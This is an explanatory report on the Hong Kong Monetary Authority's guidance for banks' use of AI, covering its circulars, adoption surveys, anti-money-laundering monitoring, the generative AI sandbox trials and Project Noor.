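# The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's AI guidance and generative AI sandbox for banks

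## The HKMA, its circulars and the spread of AI in Hong Kong's banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is Hong Kong's banking supervisor and de facto central bank. Since November 2019 it has guided banks' use of artificial intelligence mainly through circulars, which are letters to the chief executives of the institutions it supervises. Since August 2024 it has also run a sandbox with Cyberport, a technology park, where banks test generative AI with free computing power and feedback from the HKMA. The HKMA's *Keynote Speech at “Risk & Compliance Re-imagined” Seminar* (2025) describes this style of supervision as "risk-based" and "technology-neutral". Roughly, this means that a bank is responsible for a lending decision whether a clerk or a model made it, and must take more care where a mistake would do more harm.

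Three terms recur in the HKMA's documents. Its consumer-protection guidance uses BDAI as the collective term for big data analytics and artificial intelligence, and the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* (2024) includes generative AI in it. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code; large language models are the familiar example. Agentic AI plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using other systems, within set limits. In its *Fintech Promotion Blueprint* (2026), the HKMA says agentic AI emerged in 2025 and expects it to appeal to smaller banks, which want a quick return from automating repetitive, low-risk work.

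### How far a circular binds a bank

The Banking Ordinance gives its powers to the Monetary Authority, who is the HKMA's chief executive. The Monetary Authority's principal function, according to the HKMA's *The Legal and Supervisory Framework* (2026), is to promote the general stability and effective working of the banking system. Only authorized institutions may carry on banking or take deposits as a business. At the end of 2025, the three classes of authorized institution comprised 149 licensed banks, 16 restricted licence banks and 11 deposit-taking companies, according to *Banking Stability*, a chapter of the HKMA's 2025 annual report. The HKMA is also the front-line supervisor when these institutions sell securities, insurance or pension products, so it oversees AI tools that help sell funds as well as those that score loans.

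The HKMA's page on money laundering explains that circulars tell banks about new requirements "with which AIs should comply" ("AIs" here means authorized institutions) and about developments they should know of, while guidance papers help them design their own controls. Circulars are not legislation. The HKMA's *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024) states that even statutory guidelines, its highest grade of guidance, do not have the force of law. But failing to follow any guideline, statutory or not, may call into question whether a bank still meets the minimum criteria for authorization, which it must satisfy for as long as it stays in business (HKMA, 2026).

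The manual's rule covers its own modules, and the AI circulars are separate letters, so applying the rule to them requires a small inference, which looks safe. The HKMA groups guidelines and circulars together as documents that set out "expectations and requirements", and it reads the authorization criteria in the light of the same policy framework. The wording of the first AI circular, the HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also supports the inference. It says that banks "are expected to" take its principles into account, though they may apply them in proportion to the risk. In the manual's statutory guidelines, "should" and "are expected to" mark minimum standards, while "should preferably" marks good practice. Shen's *South China Morning Post* report, *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias*, called the August 2024 guidelines "non-binding",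 which is legally correct but rather misleading about the position of a bank that ignores them.

Such a bank would probably first hear about it from examiners, who discuss their findings with management and then issue a formal report with recommendations. The HKMA follows up on whether the bank has acted. The quality of risk management also counts towards a bank's CAMEL rating, a score for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. For banks incorporated in Hong Kong, that process helps the HKMA set the minimum capital each must hold, so poor controls can raise that minimum. The ordinance also provides powers of control over an institution and, in the most serious cases, allows its authorization to be suspended or revoked. The HKMA seems very unlikely to close a bank for labelling a chatbot badly, and the everyday pressure comes from examinations, ratings and the annual meeting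 with senior management.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often examiners apply that pressure to AI. The HKMA carried out 138 on-site examinations and 1,069 thematic reviews in 2025, but its published breakdown has no category for AI. The closest categories are operational and technology risk, with 28 examinations and 98 thematic reviews, and model risk management, with one examination and nine thematic reviews.

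### Timeline of AI measures, 2019 to 2026

- 1 November 2019: the HKMA sent banks twelve principles for the use of AI.
- November 2019: the HKMA added a circular with four principles for protecting consumers when banks use BDAI.
- 23 December 2019: the HKMA published a study of AI in banking, with the HKMA's *Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Application in Banking* as the press release.
- 17 April 2024: the HKMA reported on banks' transaction monitoring systems and their use of AI.
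- August 2024: the HKMA and Cyberport launched the GenA.I. Sandbox.
- 19 August 2024: the HKMA turned to customer-facing generative AI in the circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.
- 9 September 2024: the HKMA issued a circular on using AI to monitor suspicious activities.
- 27 September 2024: the HKMA announced its *Research Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector*.
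- 15 October 2025: the HKMA named a second sandbox cohort, as reported in Timothy Loh LLP's *HKMA announces second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox to advance responsible A.I. innovation*.
- 31 October 2025: the HKMA published practical lessons from the sandbox, under the circular *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*.
- 3 November 2025: the HKMA (2025) unveiled "Fintech 2030", a strategy with a strand on AI in banks.
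- 19 November 2025: the HKMA issued a circular on AI adoption against money laundering.
- 5 March 2026: a joint circular expanded the sandbox, according to RegAlert's *AI in Finance regulation in Hong Kong*.
- 2 June 2026: the HKMA warned of attacks using frontier AI models in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats*.
- 22 June 2026: the HKMA sent banks a report on AI and financial crime with the circular *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime*.
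- 15 October 2026: the HKMA published its ART framework for bank AI, as reported in Yicai's *香港金管局公布“ART”框架 推动银行业负责任应用人工智能*.
- November 2026: the HKMA launched Project SAGE, on safeguards for autonomous transactions, as reported by Cheng, in *Know your agent*.

### What the adoption surveys counted

The HKMA ran its first AI survey in August and September 2019, just before the first circular. *Reshaping Banking with Artificial Intelligence*, a study the HKMA commissioned from PwC, gives the sample as 168 banks. Among retail banks, 89% had adopted AI or planned to. Uses at the time included fraud detection, customer identity checks and back-office automation, while banks were still exploring credit scoring. The HKMA's one-page summary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Retail Banking*, describes a trend from customer-related uses towards risk management.

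PwC also scored banking functions by maturity, combining planned and actual use. A launched application earned three points, a planned one earned two points and one under study earned one point, so a bank could get two thirds of the marks for something it had not yet built.

The next survey, from May 2024, accompanied the August 2024 circular. The HKMA asked 28 authorized institutions that mainly serve retail customers whether they were adopting, or planning to adopt, BDAI in their products, services and daily operations. Twenty-one (75%) said yes, and 11 (39%) said yes for generative AI. The most common BDAI uses were automation and document processing (20 reported cases), the detection of fraud and money laundering (19) and identity checks (18), while credit assessment had eight. The institutions mostly used generative AI internally, with ten cases of summarising and translating, four of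 coding and two of drafting replies to customers. Most of these tools were off-the-shelf products from outside suppliers.

The September 2024 research paper included its own survey, but of individuals rather than banks. According to Timothy Loh LLP, a Hong Kong law firm, the sample was 137 practitioners, and there were also interviews with 16 organizations in banking, securities and insurance. The results may be useful evidence of opinion in the industry, but they can't show what share of banks use AI.

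The HKMA conducted its Tech Maturity Stock-take in January 2025 and reported the results in *Fintech Adoption* (2025). It invited every licensed bank with significant operations in Hong Kong, including all retail banks and the major foreign branches, and received 56 submissions covering 58 institutions. The questionnaire covered financial technology in general, including AI, which 75% of respondents had adopted, compared with 59% in a baseline assessment in 2022. The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, later wrote in *Transformation of Hong Kong’s Banking Sector under “Fintech 2025”* (2025) that 75% of surveyed banks "have integrated" AI into their operations.

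The HKMA's two figures of 75%, from May 2024 and January 2025, measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. The May 2024 figure combines banks that were already using the technology with banks that only had plans to, and the annex gives no split between them. Actual use would have been 75% if none of the 21 banks were still planning, but 50% if seven were. The January 2025 figure counts banks that reported having adopted AI. The samples also differ, since the stock-take included large foreign branches with little retail business, and BDAI is broader than AI because it includes big data analytics. Given these differences, the headline numbers do not show that AI use in Hong Kong's banks fell from 89% in 2019 to 59% in 2022 and then recovered. Of these comparisons, the HKMA presents only the rise from 59% to 75% as a trend.

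A third 75% figure came from a study of generative AI by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research (HKIMR), which carries out research for the city's Academy of Finance. The HKMA announced the study on 9 April 2025. According to Fintech News Hong Kong, the 75% included institutions that had implemented at least one use case, those piloting or designing one, and those merely "exploring potential investment areas". An HKMA speech that October, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2025), gave the sample as 55 financial institutions but defined the 75% more narrowly, as institutions "having implemented at least one" use case "or piloting new ones". The speech also described generative AI in banking as still at an early stage, which fits the broader definition much better.

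### AI against money laundering

The HKMA has pushed banks hardest to use AI, and tracked their progress most closely, in monitoring suspicious transactions. Traditional systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging any transfer above a threshold, and produce many false alarms that staff must review. Following its September 2024 circular, the HKMA asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether AI could do better and to draw up implementation plans based on the results.

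According to Timothy Loh LLP's *Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025), the HKMA's circular of 19 November 2025 reported that 48 institutions had assessed the feasibility of using AI in AML/CFT monitoring. Over 30% were already using it, and the HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months. Some adopters were replacing their rules-based systems outright, which meant restructuring the underlying data. Others were adding AI in pieces, usually to detect risk or rank alerts.

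The forecast has firmer support than most because the banks have given their plans to their supervisor. In June 2026 the HKMA told them to keep those plans under review and to report progress and new use cases when asked, and it arranged a workshop on agentic AI for the following day. This supervision gives banks a reason to carry out their plans, though it may also encourage them to overstate what they have completed.

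The accompanying report, the HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), describes work at four banks. One global bank concluded that tuning its old rules would not be enough and built a new detection platform with a cloud provider, aiming for fewer false positives and shorter investigations. A regional bank developed a risk model with its own staff, and a digital bank set up a watch list of faces. According to the report, more than half of financial institutions report using AI in risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated model governance across their lines of defence, meaning the business units, the risk and compliance staff, and internal audit. The report does not tie these figures to the 48 Hong Kong institutions, so they are best read as a warning about the industry in general. Over the next 24 months, the HKMA expects boards to show better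 detection with fewer unnecessary alerts, and faster investigations that do not sacrifice judgement.

### The 2026 survey, and what adoption rates leave out

HKIMR published a new report on the subject on 17 November 2026, based on a survey and interviews from January to July 2026. According to Eastmoney's *香港金融服务业人工智能应用* (2026), the report finds that 90% of financial institutions use generative AI or plan to, up from 75% in 2025. Respondents to the earlier study had expected to reach 87% in three to five years. If the two surveys counted the same things, the industry passed that level in little more than a year. However, the 90% still includes institutions that only plan to use generative AI, and the respondents come from across financial services, not only banks.

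For agentic AI, the institute separated current use from planned use. Now Finance's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* reports that 13% of institutions already use it and another 56% plan to. Combining the two, as the older figures did, would have given 69%. The obstacles institutions named most often were the difficulty of explaining an agent's output and the risk of disruption to operations, both at 54%, followed by unclear accountability at 49%.

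Even an accurate count of the banks using AI doesn't measure how extensively each one uses it. A bank where one team summarises documents with a bought-in tool counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud detection. The maturity scale in the HKMA's blueprint is more informative. It runs from no adoption through "planning", "pilot", "basic" and "advanced" to "pioneer", and "basic" means that a bank has installed technology without significantly changing its existing processes. The blueprint found that most banks run their financial technology as standalone tools that do not fundamentally transform how they work. That finding covers all financial technology, so the picture for AI alone could be somewhat better or worse.

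Results are harder still to find. KPMG (2026) reported in June that over three quarters of Hong Kong banks were deploying or piloting AI, but found from discussions with them that measurable enterprise-wide value "remains elusive for many institutions". KPMG sells advice on this problem, so its account warrants some caution, but it agrees with the blueprint. The HKMA does publish outcomes for fraud and money laundering. In 2025, a police-led taskforce of banks and regulators identified 22,740 new suspicious accounts and froze HK$306.7 million. The HKMA credits reports built on shared intelligence and does not estimate how many of those accounts the banks would have missed without AI.

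## What the 2019 and 2024 circulars ask of a bank

Three circulars, two from November 2019 and one from August 2024, set the terms on which Hong Kong's banks use AI. The HKMA's executive director for banking supervision signed the first, which deals mainly with the risks a bank takes on by using AI. Its executive director for banking conduct signed the other two, which deal with the treatment of customers. This split probably explains why some demands appear twice in slightly different words, and the differences in wording sometimes matter.

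All three state their firmest expectations with "should", the supervisory manual's term for a minimum standard. Phrases such as "preferable", "where appropriate" and "are encouraged to" give a bank more discretion.

### The twelve principles of 1 November 2019

The HKMA placed one principle under governance, seven under application design and development, and four under ongoing monitoring and maintenance.

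Governance:

1. Accountability. The board and senior management remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions, including those a self-learning system makes automatically. They should set up a governance framework and define what each of the three lines of defence does in developing and monitoring AI.

Application design and development:

2. Expertise. Developers should have the competence and experience the work needs. Senior managers should satisfy themselves that someone supervises the developers effectively, and should run programmes to recruit, train and keep skilled staff.
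3. Explainability. AI applications should be explainable to all relevant parties, with "no black-box excuse". The bank should build in a suitable level of explainability during the design phase.
4. Data quality. The bank should have a framework for keeping its data accurate and relevant. It may, for instance, score data for completeness and timeliness, and staff should pass any faults to whoever can fix them.
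5. Validation. The bank should test a model rigorously before putting it into use. It is "preferable", but no more than that, for an independent party to take part.
6. Auditability. The bank should design in logs and documentation, and keep them long enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong.
7. Outside suppliers. A bank that relies on a vendor should check that vendor against these same principles and review its services periodically.
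8. Ethics, fairness and transparency. AI-driven decisions should not discriminate against any group of consumers, even unintentionally. Before providing a service, the bank should tell the consumer that AI powers it and what the risks are.

Ongoing monitoring and maintenance:

9. Review. A model that learns from live data may change its behaviour after launch, so the bank should monitor it and, where appropriate, validate it again.
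10. Data protection. The bank should comply with the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, Hong Kong's privacy law, and where appropriate should use data stripped of identifying details.
11. Cybersecurity. Security controls should cope with attacks aimed at AI in particular, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.
12. Contingency. The bank should have controls such as a human in the loop, risk limits or sample checks. It should also be able to suspend the AI promptly and fall back on staff or conventional processes.

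The HKMA set no numerical requirements, such as an error rate, an interval between reviews or a period for keeping logs. It explained in the letter that "overly prescriptive or rigid requirements" might hold back the technology. The approach has held up fairly well. The HKMA wrote the principles three years before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2024 it could still refer banks to them for generative AI. But a bank can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. One bank might keep chatbot logs for one year and another for seven, and both could claim to have followed principle 6.

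### The consumer guidance of 5 November 2019

The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019) drew on work by the OECD and on feedback from banks, which had told the HKMA at a roundtable that they would welcome guidance on consumer protection. It covers both big data analytics and artificial intelligence (BDAI), so a bank cannot avoid it by arguing that a statistical model is not AI.

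The HKMA repeated that the board is accountable for every decision and that a bank cannot excuse a decision by saying the model is a black box. It added that the bank itself must be able to understand the model. Customers should get the same protection under the industry's codes as they would when using a conventional service. Banks should validate an application before launch and keep reviewing it for reliability, fairness, accuracy and relevance.

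Fairness requires more than avoiding discrimination. Banks should not deny people basic banking services without justification, and they should consider customers' finances, needs and digital literacy. Their models should weigh all relevant variables, and staff should be able to step in where necessary to prevent irresponsible lending, such as loans to people who cannot repay.

The longest list concerns transparency and disclosure. A bank should tell customers beforehand that a service uses BDAI, describe the risks, and disclose its approach to using their data. It should also give them a way to query a decision and have it reviewed, with a fair and accessible complaints process. Customers can ask what data the bank used and which factors affected the decision, or how the model affected it. The bank is expected to explain this only "upon customers' request and where appropriate", and not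 at all for systems that detect fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. The HKMA gave no reason for the exemption, but an obvious one is that a detailed explanation would help criminals avoid detection. The remaining items are consumer education and plain language.

Banks should comply with the privacy ordinance and take account of good practice issued by the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, who oversees the ordinance. The wording is weaker on designing privacy in from the start and collecting as little data as possible for as short a time as possible, which banks should "consider". Where a bank needs a customer's consent, it should make the request as clear as it can.

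The HKMA also invited the industry to develop worked examples of how to apply the guidance, leaving banks to fill in some of the missing detail.

### What the August 2024 circular added

By 2024 the HKMA saw generative AI moving from internal use towards customers, and listed chatbots, targeted marketing and robo-advisers (automated investment advice) among the likely applications. It told banks to "apply and extend" the 2019 consumer guidance to such uses, and reprinted that guidance as an annex with its substance unchanged. The new principles cover only customer-facing applications, so a tool that summarises documents for a loan officer falls under the 2019 circulars alone.

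Under the 2024 circular's governance guidance, the board and senior management should consider the effect on customers through a suitable committee. They should define the scope of each application clearly so that staff do not use it for other purposes, put policies and controls in place, and have the models properly validated. In the early stage of deployment, banks "should adopt" a human in the loop, meaning that a person keeps control of decision-making and ensures that the output is accurate and not misleading. In 2019 the HKMA mentioned this arrangement only as one example of a control.

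Under the additions on fairness, banks should ensure that the output does not lead to unfair bias or disadvantage, but they need only "give consideration to" particular methods, such as anonymising some categories of data or training on a representative sample of the population. In the early stage, banks should also let customers decline generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in its decisions, "as far as practicable". A bank that cannot offer this should provide a channel for customers to have the decisions reviewed, and the HKMA will also accept other measures with the same effect. In *Opening remarks*, at a conference in April 2025, the HKMA's Darryl Chan described the option without the words "as far as practicable", which makes it sound firmer than the circular does.

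The HKMA tied both the human in the loop and the opt-out to the "early stage" but did not define that period. A cautious bank might keep them until it has a long record of accurate answers, while a less cautious one might drop them after a first quarter without problems. Customers would keep at least the right to have a decision reviewed, because the 2019 circular set no time limit on it.

The guidance on disclosure also has no time limit. Banks should tell customers that they are using generative AI and explain its purpose and limitations. The most important limitation is probably hallucination, the HKMA's term for output that looks realistic but is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.

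For personal data, banks should comply with the ordinance and "pay due regard" to the privacy commissioner's work on AI, including ethical guidance from August 2021 and a model framework from June 2024. The law firm HSF Kramer describes compliance with the 2021 guidance as voluntary, although the ordinance itself is mandatory. A bank may depart from the commissioner's recommendations, but because it is expected to pay due regard to them, it would be wise to record why.

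At the end, in its weakest wording, the HKMA "encouraged" banks to explore using AI to protect customers, so a bank that does nothing in response breaches no expectation. It suggested using AI to identify vulnerable people, spot customers who need a product explained more fully, and send fraud alerts about risky transactions. The HKMA observed that the technology that lets a bank target a product at one individual could also help it see who needs protection.

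### A loan chatbot, from design to complaint

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer questions about its personal loans. It plans to buy a large language model from a supplier and connect it to the bank's loan documents.

The bank first decides what the chatbot is for, which meets the 2024 requirement for a clearly defined scope. The chatbot may explain interest rates, fees and eligibility, but it may not approve loans or recommend investments. A committee considers how a wrong answer could harm a customer. Principle 7 requires due diligence on the supplier, and under principle 4 someone has to make sure that the chatbot uses the current loan terms. The developers build in logs of each conversation to follow principle 6. Customers will type in their incomes and debts, so the bank also considers how little of this information it can store, under the privacy heading of the 2019 consumer guidance.

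Principle 5 calls for rigorous testing before launch. Staff might ask the chatbot several hundred questions in Chinese and English and compare the answers with the loan terms. If the Chinese answers were noticeably worse, the bank would have a fairness problem under the 2024 circular as well as an accuracy problem. Under principle 11, the security team tries to trick the chatbot into revealing other customers' details.

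At launch, a notice above the chat window tells customers that generative AI writes the answers, that it is there to explain loans, and that it can make mistakes. The notice addresses principle 8 and the disclosure headings of both consumer circulars. Customers can opt out by pressing a button that transfers them to a member of staff. Keeping a human in the loop is harder. If an employee has to approve every reply, the bank saves little time, but if employees only read a sample of conversations afterwards, they cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer. The HKMA describes a person retaining control to ensure that outputs are accurate, which seems to favour approval beforehand, at least for answers about money, though the circular does not settle the question.

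Three months later, a customer asks the chatbot whether she can repay early without a charge, and it wrongly tells her that she can. She takes the loan, repays it early and complains when the bank bills her HK$4,000 for the early repayment fee in her agreement.

The 2019 consumer guidance gives her an accessible and fair complaints process. She might also ask for a review of the chatbot's "decision", but a wrong answer probably does not count as one, since the chatbot decided nothing about her loan. A complaint is the safer route because the complaints provision covers products and services based on BDAI, whether or not they involve a decision. Staff retrieve the conversation from the logs. Principle 1 prevents the bank from shifting responsibility for the error to the model or its supplier. If other customers received the same answer, principle 12 points to suspending the chatbot and sending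 questions to staff, and principle 9 points to validating it again before it returns to service. The circulars do not specify whether the bank must refund the HK$4,000. That depends on the complaints process and, if she takes it further, on the law of contract and misrepresentation.

### "No black-box excuse" and large language models

Suppose the customer also asks why the chatbot gave her the wrong answer. The bank might find that the chatbot had retrieved an outdated document. But if the chatbot had the correct terms and still got them wrong, no one could give her a complete explanation. A large language model produces text through calculations over billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can interpret only parts of that process. The bank could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would also be generated text and may not match the computation that produced the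 first answer. The bank often has less information than the researchers, since it bought the model and may never see the training data.

The HKMA cannot have meant its demand that a bank understand its models to rule out large language models, though read literally it would. The 2024 circular named "lack of explainability" as a risk of generative AI and went on to explain how banks should deploy the technology. Principle 3 allows for this because it calls for a level of explainability that is "appropriate and commensurate with the materiality" of the application.

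The word "excuse" in principle 3 surely implies that a bank may use a model it cannot fully explain, provided that it takes responsibility for the results. Raymond Chan, who signed the twelve principles, took this view in January 2026. According to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), he warned that the HKMA would never accept a bank blaming a machine for problems in its internal controls. But principle 3 must mean more than this, because accountability already has its own principle, and principle 3 calls for measures during the design phase, which would be pointless if taking responsibility afterwards were enough.

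It makes more sense to ask what the explanation is for. Staff need to find and correct the chatbot's errors. They can do much of this without knowing why the model chose each word, as long as they can see which documents it used, what instructions it had and how often it failed in testing. For example, anyone can check an answer about fees against the loan agreement.

A refused loan applicant, by contrast, has no document in which to look up the right answer. She needs to know what counted against her, and the 2019 consumer guidance entitles her to ask. A useful explanation might be that her existing debts weighed most heavily and that the bank would have approved a smaller loan. A bank can provide this fairly easily if a simple scoring model makes the decision and the language model only drafts the letter. If the language model makes the decision, the bank may give her a plausible story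 instead of the real reason. On this interpretation, "appropriate" explainability allows banks to use language models but counts heavily against letting them decide who gets credit. The 2019 and 2024 circulars do not make this distinction explicitly.

### Stricter wording for alternative data

On 26 March 2026, the HKMA issued a circular on alternative data, which is information from outside ordinary credit records, such as utility payments, online shopping, social media activity and a phone's location. This data can help a lender assess people with little credit history, but it can also reveal a great deal about them. Under the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data* (2026), banks should obtain explicit consent before collecting or using such data, take only what is necessary, and test their credit models for unfair bias. They should also audit their compliance at least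 once a year, whereas the HKMA avoided setting fixed intervals like this in 2019.

The models should be "highly interpretable", and banks should be able to explain the decisions to customers. The circular does not qualify either point with "where appropriate", although it allows a risk-based approach overall. It is hard to see how a bank could describe a large language model as highly interpretable, so a bank that used one to judge borrowers by their phone records would have difficulty defending that choice to an examiner.

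The HKMA also reminded banks in this letter to refer to all three earlier circulars when they use AI, so the 2019 texts were still in use more than six years later. China News Service's report on the ART framework of October 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, mentions no plan to withdraw them.

### Project Noor

The HKMA is also helping to build a tool for examining models through Project Noor. The Hong Kong centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, leads the project, with the HKMA, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank as partners. It launched on 18 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). The HKMA (2025) says lessons from the first round of its sandbox guided the start of the project. In *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and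 Compliance Summit 2026*, Carmen Chu (2026) called principles "important starting points rather than the destination" and presented Project Noor as a way of turning them into practice.

According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025), the prototype will use explainable AI techniques to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. In a mortgage case, a supervisor might alter the applicant's income slightly to see whether the decision changes, or compare the results for two similar applicants. The supervisor could then check a model for fairness and robustness without relying on the bank's own account of it. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* says supervisors need enough technical literacy to challenge a bank's advanced models, but need not be able to build such models themselves.

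The BIS Innovation Hub originally described a tool for supervisors, but in September 2026 the HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said it would help both banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. Hong Kong China News Agency reported on 4 September that the partners expected to test a prototype in the following quarter and hoped to release the toolkit in early 2027, when the HKMA would offer it to banks. METROHK, a local news site, reported that the toolkit would assess explainability as well as reliability.

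Noor will probably help more with lending models than with chatbots. The BIS Innovation Hub's examples are mortgage approvals, card limits and fraud flags, where a model turns a set of facts into a score or a yes or no. It is much less clear what listing the factors behind a paragraph of text would mean, although Central Banking reports that the project also aims to understand false information generated by models. Explanations that list factors are approximations, and two methods can rank the same factors differently. The BIS Innovation Hub does not intend Noor to set a definitive standard, and it leaves each bank responsible for explaining the models it uses.

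## How the sandbox works and what its trials found

The 2019 and 2024 circulars largely leave banks to work out how to test a model or stop it from inventing answers. The HKMA set up the GenA.I. Sandbox partly to help with this. The HKMA (2024) wrote that its 2019 principles remained "highly relevant" to generative AI, but that the technology might need more practical guidance, which the sandbox would help develop.

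### From proposal to published lessons

Banks first propose use cases, and a committee of academics and experts from the HKMA and Cyberport ranks them. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), the report on the first round of trials, lists four criteria: novelty, technical complexity, potential benefit to the rest of the industry, and fair use of the shared computing power. These criteria favour ambitious projects, and an off-the-shelf tool for summarising documents would probably not be accepted. The trials are therefore not a representative sample of how banks use AI.

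The chosen banks move in stages onto a dedicated platform at Cyberport's Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Centre. There they can train or adapt models and connect them to collections of documents, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Empowering Digital Transformation through the GenA.I. Sandbox*. The HKMA and Cyberport give supervisory and technical guidance throughout the trials, so banks can learn of objections while they can still change the design.

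After the trials, the HKMA shares the lessons. It presented the first report on 31 October 2025 at a symposium for more than 500 practitioners, and unveiled a pilot chatbot there that answers questions about the sandbox's findings. The covering circular only "encourage[s]" banks to review the report and use its insights, so they are free to use other techniques.

Banks pay nothing for the computing power. The HKMA says this helps them check a tool's accuracy, explainability, consistency and security before they invest in it. They also get the HKMA's opinion early, which may be as valuable to them as the free computing power.

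In its announcements of the two cohorts, the HKMA does not offer to relax any rules, as financial regulators often do for limited tests in a sandbox. A bank that offers customers a chatbot it tested in the sandbox must still follow the August 2024 circular, and completing a trial does not appear to count as approval.

### The two bank cohorts

The HKMA roughly doubled the scheme in its second round.

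| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 December 2024 | 15 October 2025 |
| Proposals received | Over 40 | Over 60 |
| Use cases selected | 15 | 27 |
| Banks | 10 | 20 |
| Technology partners | 4 | 14 |
| Start of trials | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |

The first cohort included the city's largest banks, such as HSBC, Bank of China (Hong Kong), Standard Chartered and Hang Seng, as well as Citibank, Société Générale and the digital bank Livi. Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were two of the four technology partners. Typical projects used generative AI to draft reports of suspicious transactions, help staff assess loans or investigate fraud, and answer customers' questions.

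Six of the ten banks returned for the second cohort, and 14 new ones joined. The HKMA's *Second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2025) lists Bank of East Asia, Ant Bank and the much smaller Tai Sang Bank among the newcomers. Proposed projects included a team of AI agents to manage a loan portfolio, a customer-service voicebot, and defences against fake faces at login.

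Between the two rounds, the HKMA added the GenA.I. Sandbox Collaboratory, a series of workshops where banks and technology companies turn a problem into a use case they can test. The HKMA (2025) planned one workshop on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, and invited digital banks, small and medium-sized banks, and technology firms. The workshops could help banks that know their problem but have no engineers to design a solution.

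### Where "AI versus AI" came from

In April 2025, Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, introduced "AI versus AI" as a theme for the second cohort. He encouraged banks to bring AI into their second line of defence (risk and compliance) and their third (internal audit). For example, a compliance team might use its own model to review replies from the retail business's chatbot.

The HKMA uses the phrase both for checking AI output with another AI system, as in the compliance example, and for countering AI-enabled fraud. To counter fraud, several second-cohort banks planned to attack their own systems with simulated deepfakes to find the weak points. Banks in the first cohort had already used language models to check AI output by grading other models' answers. The HKMA later applied the theme to AI agents in Sandbox++, the 2026 extension of the scheme.

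### Preparing the data

According to the HKMA's report, preparing data often took banks at least as much time and money as fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from a particular field.

Banks typically divided their examples into three sets. They trained the model on 70% or 80%, used a second set to compare versions, and held back about 10% for a final test. The final test can reveal overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and then fails on new ones. One bank found that overfitting was causing hallucinations when its model extracted details from fraud alerts. The bank had too few examples, so it added variations of its transaction records.

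To protect customers, banks masked names and identity card numbers, or replaced account numbers with random codes and kept the key outside the model. Several used synthetic data, which imitates the patterns of real records but contains no real customer data.

The report's fullest example is a chatbot for English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. Staff selected material from the bank's public websites by hand and wrote questions and answers in English. They then fine-tuned a small trial model and found that it performed unevenly across the three languages. To address this, the bank generated both Chinese sets from the English one, so that all three covered the same material. It tested the model on new questions and wrote more examples for the subjects where the model did badly. It also used a language model to generate other ways customers might phrase each question, and experts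 checked the results.

### Adapting a model

Prompt engineering, the cheapest way to adapt a general model, means writing better instructions for it, perhaps with a few worked examples. However, small changes in wording can alter the output, and banks generally found that prompts alone did not give consistently good results.

Many banks in the sandbox added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. When information such as a fee changes, the bank can update the document without retraining the model. The search does make each answer slower.

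Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and needs a lot of computing power. Many banks instead chose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For example, if one layer of a model is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers, W, it has about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. BA is the same size as W, but training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% of the original total. One bank reported that LoRA greatly reduced its hardware needs and reduced accuracy by less than 3% compared with full fine-tuning.

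Banks could also save time by choosing a smaller model. One bank compared two models from the same family and found that the 14-billion-parameter version took about half as long as the 32-billion version and achieved around 80% of its performance. The HKMA calls the smaller model the more efficient choice for high-volume work and live chat. Whether it is the better choice surely depends on what it does worse, because wrong fees would do much more harm than clumsier phrasing.

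### Judging the output

One bank wanted a model to draft suspicious transaction reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering. It used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE. Both measure how much the words and phrases in a machine's text overlap with those in a human-written one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With improved prompts, the model scored below 0.02 on both. After the bank fine-tuned it on 1,000 annotated examples, it scored above 0.86.

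The improvement is huge, but the score only measures how closely a draft resembles the experts' reports. If a draft gave a transfer as HK$90,000 instead of HK$900,000, nearly all the words would still match and the score would hardly change. The HKMA concluded that the model was a viable tool for "augmenting investigative workflows", which seems fair as long as an investigator checks the facts.

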